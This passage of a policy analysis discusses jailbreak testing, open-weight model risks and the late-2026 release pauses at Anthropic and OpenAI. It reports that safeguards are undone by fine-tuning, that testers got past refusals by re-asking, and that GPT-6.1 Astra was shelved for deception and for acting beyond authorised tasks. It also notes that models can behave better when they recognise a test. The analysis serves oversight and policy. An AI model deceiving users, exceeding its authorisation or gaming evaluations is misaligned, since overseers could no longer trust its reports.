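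Jailbreak tests are especially awkward as a pass mark because luck affects how long it takes to find a jailbreak. Suppose a model passes if one expert team finds no universal jailbreak in 40 hours, and the team's chance of finding one stays the same from hour to hour. A weak model that takes 20 hours to break on average would still pass about 14% of the time (e⁻² ≈ 0.14), and a strong one that takes 200 hours would fail about 18% of the time (1 − e⁻⁰·² ≈ 0.18).

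Officials could make far fewer mistakes by using several teams. If five teams worked independently for 40 hours each, and a model passed when no more than two of them succeeded, the weak model would pass only about 2% of the time and the strong one would fail about 4% of the time. This would take five times as much skilled labour, and few people can do the work. It also would not show whether 40 hours was the right requirement. But developers already make the same judgement when they decide to release a model, usually without publishing a pass mark.

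Approval could also protect the largest companies from competition. A $5 million evaluation would take 1% of revenue from a developer earning $500 million, but only 0.025% from one earning $20 billion. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. Legislators can reduce this advantage by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does for most of its duties, or by funding the tests with a fee based on revenue. A small company with a very dangerous model would still need testing, because a jailbreak of that model would do as much harm as if a large company had built it.

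Foreign rivals are a harder problem, because if American developers have to wait and Chinese ones do not, users may move to Chinese products, some of which have resisted jailbreaks poorly. Congress could require approval for every advanced chatbot offered in the United States, wherever its developer is based, but this would not affect sales elsewhere. A fixed 30-day review would make each model a month late, but the delay would not grow with every release, because the company could work on the next model in the meantime. A lengthening queue would be much more damaging.

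Some critics want Congress to act only if its law replaces the states' rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. For jailbreaks, the patchwork is still quite small. California and New York use the same definition of an incident, and a company that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Both states can also accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule. Costs would rise if several states each required their own outside evaluation, as more may do after Illinois. A federal test that states agreed to recognise would avoid that duplication, and states could still set stricter rules for harms it does not cover.

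## Models whose weights are public

A regulator can delay or withdraw a chatbot only while its developer controls the model. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), most of the safeguards described so far stop working, and an order like the one against Claude Fable 5 cannot recall downloaded copies. The best open-weight models are less capable than the best hosted chatbots, but they are only months behind in hacking.

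### What a download leaves behind

Someone who runs a downloaded model can simply leave out the classifiers, and the developer never sees the requests.

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, which is part of the weights, but the user can undo it with more training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a few hundred training steps, at negligible cost, restored abilities that developers had suppressed through refusal training.

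Attackers may not need to do that. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that less progress had been made in defending open-weight models than hosted ones, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

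### The gap in hacking ability

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with closed models released earlier. The models got up to five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. Eighteen of the tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed an expert with at least ten years' practice. AISI then identified the closed models with similar success rates and counted the months between their release and that of the open-weight models.

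AISI also tested the models on a longer task, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish.

| Open model | Closed models it matched on short tasks | Gap on short tasks | Result on the simulated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Got as far as Opus 4.5, released less than 7 months earlier |
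| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Fell short of Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI estimates the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was probably further behind on the network attack, because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models for hacking even when it was released. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

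Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if the model failed by chance, but not if it lacked the skill for the next step.

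### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined the model together and published their first results on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

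In the second test, an attack on AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its success rate of less than 1% to about 45%. A real company would be harder to break into, because the simulated network had no active defenders and its designers had deliberately left a way through.

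Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in either test. The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would have given an attacker less help than these figures suggest. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence. A licence may restrain law-abiding companies, but criminals can ignore it.

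Kimi K3 can be far less capable than the best closed models and still be only months behind them, because closed models improved so quickly. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### How long a hosted model can withhold an ability

AISI calls the period between hosted models gaining a dangerous ability and open models gaining it "preparation time". During that period, developers of the hosted models can keep the ability from the public and give selected defenders access to it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Once an open model has the ability, an attacker who cannot jailbreak a hosted model can use the open one instead.

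Suppose a hosted model gains a new hacking ability on 1 January and an open model matches it on 1 June. Perfect safeguards on the hosted model would delay attackers by five months. If a universal jailbreak worked throughout February, attackers would have the ability for that month and again from June. Stronger safeguards in July would do very little to keep this ability from attackers, though they would still help restrict access to newer ones. By then, a jailbreak of the hosted model would also score lower for capability gain.

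A slow repair matters more when this lead is shorter. A jailbreak that stayed open for 19 days, the length of time Fable 5 was offline, would take up 9% of a seven-month lead and 16% of a four-month one. Another hosted product with poor protection, such as Grok 4.5, can also end the lead early, because attackers can use its abilities without waiting for an open model.

If the gap of 4 to 7 months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump made in April, so defenders may have longer than the average gap. Hardware also slows the spread a little, because some open models need specialised machines, although others run on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

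### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training

Since users can undo safeguards that a developer adds after pre-training, some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. They use a classifier to find documents about topics such as biological weapons, remove them from the training data and train the model from scratch on the rest. The aim is a model that lacks the knowledge to answer dangerous questions, even if it no longer refuses them.

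*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an Anthropic experiment that filtered pretraining data to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to random guessing, while its useful abilities survived. If random guessing scored 25% and an unfiltered model 55%, for example, the filtered model would score about 45% and still have a good deal of harmful knowledge.

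In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore knowledge that had been filtered out of a model's training data. Restoring it in a model with 6.9 billion parameters took up to 10,000 further training steps, whereas a few hundred can undo refusal training. Casper, who works at AISI, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

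This sounds too confident, because Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such training run costs about $50 in computing time, if the attacker already has suitable texts and knows how to train a model. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one layer of defence among several.

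### AISI's results on protein models

Protein language models learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them, for example, to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some exclude data on many viruses from training. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited this filtering to justify open release.

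Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, published a test of this safeguard in October 2026. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the database.

The filter mainly affected performance on viral proteins. The team measured how well each model's predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Between the smallest and the largest model size, agreement on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, it rose by almost the same amount for both groups (0.232 and 0.231). The protection varied between viruses. In one test of the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV,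 accounted for more than three-quarters of the lost performance.

The team then trained the filtered models on the missing viral proteins, which restored nearly all the lost performance at every model size. Training the largest model took the equivalent of 12 to 20 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79.

Larger models cost more to restore, so filtering may offer more protection as models grow. The model with 3 billion parameters was 20 times as large as the one with 150 million, and took between 32 and 83 times as much computing to restore. If that pattern continued, restoring a model with 60 billion parameters would cost roughly $1,500 to $6,500, still well below the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues assume a novice attacker might have.

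The true cost of restoring performance could be higher, because Maiwald and colleagues did not count the work of finding and preparing the data, which is mostly public for proteins but may not be in other fields. It could also be lower, because they tested only one method and cheaper ones may exist. They trained each model only once, used a single design and measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

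AISI concludes that filtering is "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly argues that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse open biological models but does not block them. That delay is useful but is a weak reason to publish a model that would be dangerous without the filter.

### The case for publishing weights

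Open-weight models have benefits that hosted chatbots cannot fully match. AISI notes that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to a particular task and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the text of a letter that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed in July. The signers compare open models to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and is used by the US military. They were responding to reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Reuters' *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), the signers warned lawmakers that premature limits could harm competition.

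Competition is a strong argument for open weights, because a customer who can switch to a free model has more power over OpenAI or Anthropic. The signers also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips needed to run models, whoever develops them. But Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, also signed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

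Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Defenders can run an open model on confidential data, and no classifier will wrongly flag their work as an attack. Hugging Face, for example, used open-weight models to defend itself against an attack, according to The Decoder. The signers also argue that closed models are not inherently safe, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). AISI's record of universal jailbreaks supports this argument, but a developer can still fix a hosted model after someone jailbreaks it.

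Anthropic did not sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denied that the company had ever called for a ban and described open models without dangerous abilities as a public good. He wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds his worries about cyberattacks credible, but warns that limits on access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

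### Release thresholds

A release threshold would bar developers from publishing the weights of any model whose dangerous abilities exceeded a set level. Testers would have to measure those abilities after trying to remove the model's refusals and restore any filtered knowledge, since an attacker could do the same. If the model still stayed below the threshold, its lack of safeguards would matter much less.

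Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the voluntary American testing framework leaves out open-weight models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with advanced abilities and national security risks. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open models.

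*Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles and need different oversight. They do, but the difference makes testing before release more important for open models. OpenAI can add a classifier to GPT-6 Astra months after launch, while a developer that publishes weights can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

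A better defence of the exemption is that most of the capable open models are Chinese. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework works because American companies want the government's goodwill, which Chinese developers do not care about. China's position is unsettled. President Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and control (Webster, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

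Unilateral measures have limited reach. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only if officials apply them at the right points. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would do little against attackers, who could download the same files. Hedlin instead wants the United States to develop safer open models. These would help businesses and researchers, but attackers would still choose the least protected model available.

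### Staged access

Developers can also release a model in stages, offering it first as a hosted service and publishing the weights later. Kimi K3 followed this order, with 11 days planned between the two steps. AISI and CAISI published their findings four days before the weights were due, which left very little time to act on them. A gap of several months would let testers find dangerous abilities while the developer could still withhold the weights, and would let defenders use the hosted model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

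Developers could also make two versions of a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. Trusted researchers could use the full version, and the public would get the reduced one. A jailbreak might unlock dangerous knowledge in Fable 5, but not in this public version, which would no longer contain it.

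Other AI systems may weaken this kind of control. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether coding agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited public information. AISI expects agents to get better at this. If they can rebuild a tool that its developer has withheld, access rules will protect it for less time.

Governments could also restrict the data needed to restore a filtered ability. Maiwald and colleagues found this approach encouraging because their models learned little about a particular family of viruses from data on other families. But most viral sequences are already public, so restrictions would mainly help with new ones.

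### Stronger defences in society

If open models eventually gain most of the abilities of today's hosted ones, people need to use the months before then to prepare. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI for defence. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time, although customers still have to install the updates.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against, and Amodei worries that attackers may outpace defenders. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats. It is backed by up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Such work may take longer than the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for hacking. Even the first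 Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists developed exceptionally fast, took about 11 months to reach the public.

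## Model releases held back by developers in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers against misuse were not good enough. This is the clearest admission so far by a leading developer that its defences had fallen behind its models. Two months earlier OpenAI had shelved a model because of its behaviour, not because people could jailbreak it.

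### What Anthropic paused

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) mostly sets out ideas for legislation but also lists steps that Anthropic has already taken. In a passage that Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he writes that the company has delayed some launches because its classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause will last until the classifiers improve, and he gives no date.

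Neither Johnson nor IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) names the delayed models or gives the test results that fell short. The classifiers may have missed too many jailbreaks, or caught enough of them only by also flagging too many harmless messages.

Amodei's wording suggests that the standard rises with a model's abilities, so a developer can fall behind even if its classifiers don't get worse. For example, if a classifier misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and a new model's answers would do five times as much damage as the old model's, the classifier would have to miss only one in 5,000 to keep the expected harm the same.

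Anthropic announced three other restrictions in the same essay, each with its own purpose.

| What Anthropic restricted | Reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the required standard | When the classifiers improve |
| Staff use of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | No date given |
| Pretraining of the next model | Protection against theft, and better alignment | January 2027, or later if progress is too slow |
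| Use of a newly trained frontier model to make later models more capable | Time to examine the model first | 14 days after training |

Some news reports confused the training delay with the release pause, though only the pause is a direct response to weak defences against misuse. Johnson's article, for example, opens with a six-week delay to a release, but the six weeks apply to training. The training delay affects a model that does not exist yet, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that current products stay on sale. The delay may also do little to slow progress, because smaller research projects continue. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

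### The release of Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5.2 then set a record on an AI capabilities index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic's release of its most capable public model may seem odd, given that its classifiers were inadequate.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic considered its classifiers good enough for Fable 5.2 but not for the models due to follow it. Fable 5.2 may instead have been one of the delayed models itself, released once its safeguards had passed, since Amodei wrote only that the pause was recent. In either case, users would benefit from knowing by how much Fable 5.2 exceeded the standard, because a model that barely met it in November could fall below it as soon as someone found a better jailbreak.

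The pause covers general release, so it might not stop Anthropic from giving a new model to selected organisations, as it has done with its Mythos models. Limiting access would then prevent some of the misuse that the classifiers cannot. Defenders would get the model early, but everyone else would have to wait without knowing how long.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users authorised.

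Unlike a jailbreak, an alignment failure can affect an honest user. For example, an agent might change files it had no permission to touch and then deny it. Classifiers that screen for weapons or hacking would often miss this because the conversation may mention neither.

Anthropic can release the same model once it has improved its classifiers, whereas OpenAI had to change how its model behaved. The next version OpenAI released was GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

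OpenAI's decision to shelve the model shows that it was willing to give up a planned release over a failed safety test. The decision is weak evidence about jailbreak defences, since a model can resist jailbreaks well and still mislead its users, or be honest with them and still be easy to jailbreak. A regulator would need to test for both problems.

### Company rules on when to release

Most leading developers have written policies that require them to test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. If it has, they must put stronger safeguards in place before release. Under its policy, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with classifiers for weapons-related content because it could not rule out that the model had crossed such a threshold.

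OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly required safeguards before release for models with "high" capability, and also during development for those with "critical" capability. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

In November 2026 OpenAI described a stricter procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Staff who want to release a model must now make a safety case showing that it is safe, so missing evidence counts against them, but OpenAI still judges whether the case is convincing. The company reviews each model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI writes that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

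In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an unconditional promise from its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to make them safe. According to Time magazine, Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

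Keeping the old promise would have put Anthropic at a serious disadvantage if competitors carried on, and a company may be more likely to keep a modest promise than an extreme one. But the new condition weakens the promise most when competition is closest. On 17 November, eight days after Anthropic announced Fable 5.2, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. Anthropic could have argued that it no longer had a lead, so its promise to delay did not apply.

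Anthropic paused its releases voluntarily, which counts in its favour, but it can also easily end the pause. California can enforce a developer's published safety framework under SB 53, but would find it much harder to enforce a standard that appears only in an essay by the chief executive. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei describes the company's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

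### Competition and the share price

Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had warned in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

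Competition also limits how much one company's pause can protect the public. If Anthropic held back a model for ten weeks, and a rival released one four weeks into the pause that was equally capable overall but had weaker safeguards, attackers would have to wait only four weeks for those abilities. For the remaining six weeks, Anthropic would lose sales while attackers used the rival's model. The pause would still keep them from using Anthropic's model, which could matter if it was better at some dangerous task.

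Amodei believes that a careful company can change its rivals' behaviour, which he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He accepts that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

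Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this is a good trade. He thinks Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and that its own safety standards are still far too low. He adds that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

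Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November after the announcement, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had listed on the stock market on 19 November. The rise doesn't prove that investors reward restraint. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Some buyers may have been reacting to those rumours, or may have taken the pause as a sign that the unreleased models were very good.

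Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, and announced the pause eleven days after trading began. The timing is somewhat suspicious, because the company may have wanted a strong product for the share sale. But the same sequence could also have occurred if its classifiers failed only on later models, and no public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

### Critics and embedded evaluators

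Many of Anthropic's critics come from the AI safety community, where the company once had its closest allies. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with it in recent months, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

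These critics object mainly to how fast Anthropic develops AI, so delaying the release of finished models does not address their objection. Anthropic can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, apart from the 14-day wait and any limits on staff use. After examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the increase due to help from AI. If that continues, the people who build the classifiers will have less time to prepare for each new level of ability. But they may also get more help from AI, and Anthropic is moving over 100 more technical employees to alignment, security and related work.

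In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He was replying to Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up. Karpf agrees that commercial competition leads to the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A general slowdown could protect its lead, even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

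Outside evaluators could make Anthropic's restraint easier to trust. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have "employee-like access" to the company's models. Evaluators with such access can watch how decisions are made and test safeguards before the public depends on them. They could confirm that the classifiers had improved before Anthropic ended the pause, and that the company had not simply lowered its standard.

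Outside evaluators such as METR currently have access because Anthropic invited them, which may discourage them from publishing bad news, although METR's finding about the speed of development was inconvenient for the company. Parekh compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but banks, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask their supervisors to leave. Amodei wants the law to require such access at every frontier developer.

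### Amodei's proposal to make release conditional

Amodei wants the law to restrict every frontier developer as Anthropic has restricted itself. He proposes "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless their safety and security have improved to match. As in his June proposal, officials could stop a release if tests showed an unacceptable risk to the public. The new proposal would also let them stop a model's training or its use inside the company. This power is broader than the one in Anthropic's own draft bill, which required the danger to be imminent. Bills before Congress would create similar powers.

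The decisions would follow a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary and secret judgements of the kind that Anthropic complained about in June. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. A developer that complied would still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care and someone was harmed.

Such a law would remove much of the disadvantage of acting alone, because two companies with equally inadequate classifiers would both have to wait. It would also reward good defensive work. If two companies had equally capable models, and one needed three weeks to build strong enough classifiers while the other needed ten, the first could sell its model for seven weeks before the second could compete. Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, but Johnson reports that Amodei prefers blocking models because it gives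 companies this kind of incentive.

### Objections to the proposal

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that such rules act too late. A developer that waits until the last moment may be unable to stop in time, and thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for making one, before its release. Amodei's version partly answers this objection because it also covers training and internal use. The objection is weaker for jailbreaks, since ordinary attackers can't jailbreak a hosted model until they have access to it.

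Westover also doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Officials would have to rely on loose judgements while companies pressed them for approval. They could end up approving weak models, which he calls "safetywashing", and could more easily favour one company over another. Lifland agrees that disputed judgements are unavoidable, but still wants the government to have the power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

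This problem is less severe for jailbreaks than for alignment. The hours experts need to break a safeguard and the number of harmless requests it blocks are uncertain measures, but they are direct evidence of how well it works. Nobody has an equally direct test of whether a model would deceive its users in an unfamiliar situation, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Legislators could sensibly begin with rules on misuse safeguards and add rules on alignment when the tests improve.

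Westover warns that developers would have less reason to release models or run tests in which the models might behave badly, so the public would know less about what AI can do. A developer might also try to keep a model's measured abilities just below the threshold. Tests by outsiders with full access would make this harder, if the law protected the testers when they reported an unwelcome result.

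The rule would be hardest on open-weight models, which users can run without a classifier. It would in effect ban publishing the weights of any model above the threshold. That may be justified for the most dangerous abilities, but it would not bind a Chinese developer that published its model from abroad. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

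In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting research on new capabilities instead of judging each model. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would check the figures, and a cap on capabilities research would shift some computing power to other work. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% of computing power, while safeguard classifiers rise from 4% to 11%. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI doing AI research, by about a year.

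A cap would give safeguard developers more time and computing power, and officials could check compliance without judging a model's safety. But a company could obey the cap and still release a model with a classifier that an expert could break in ten minutes. A release rule would block that model but do little to slow research, so legislators could reasonably adopt both.

Someone still has to specify the details of either approach. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, and warns that politicians will rush to adopt a flawed version if no better one is ready. For a rule on releases, the missing details include how long a safeguard must resist expert attack, how many harmless requests it may block, and how quickly officials must decide. Anthropic could help by publishing the standard that its classifiers failed to meet.
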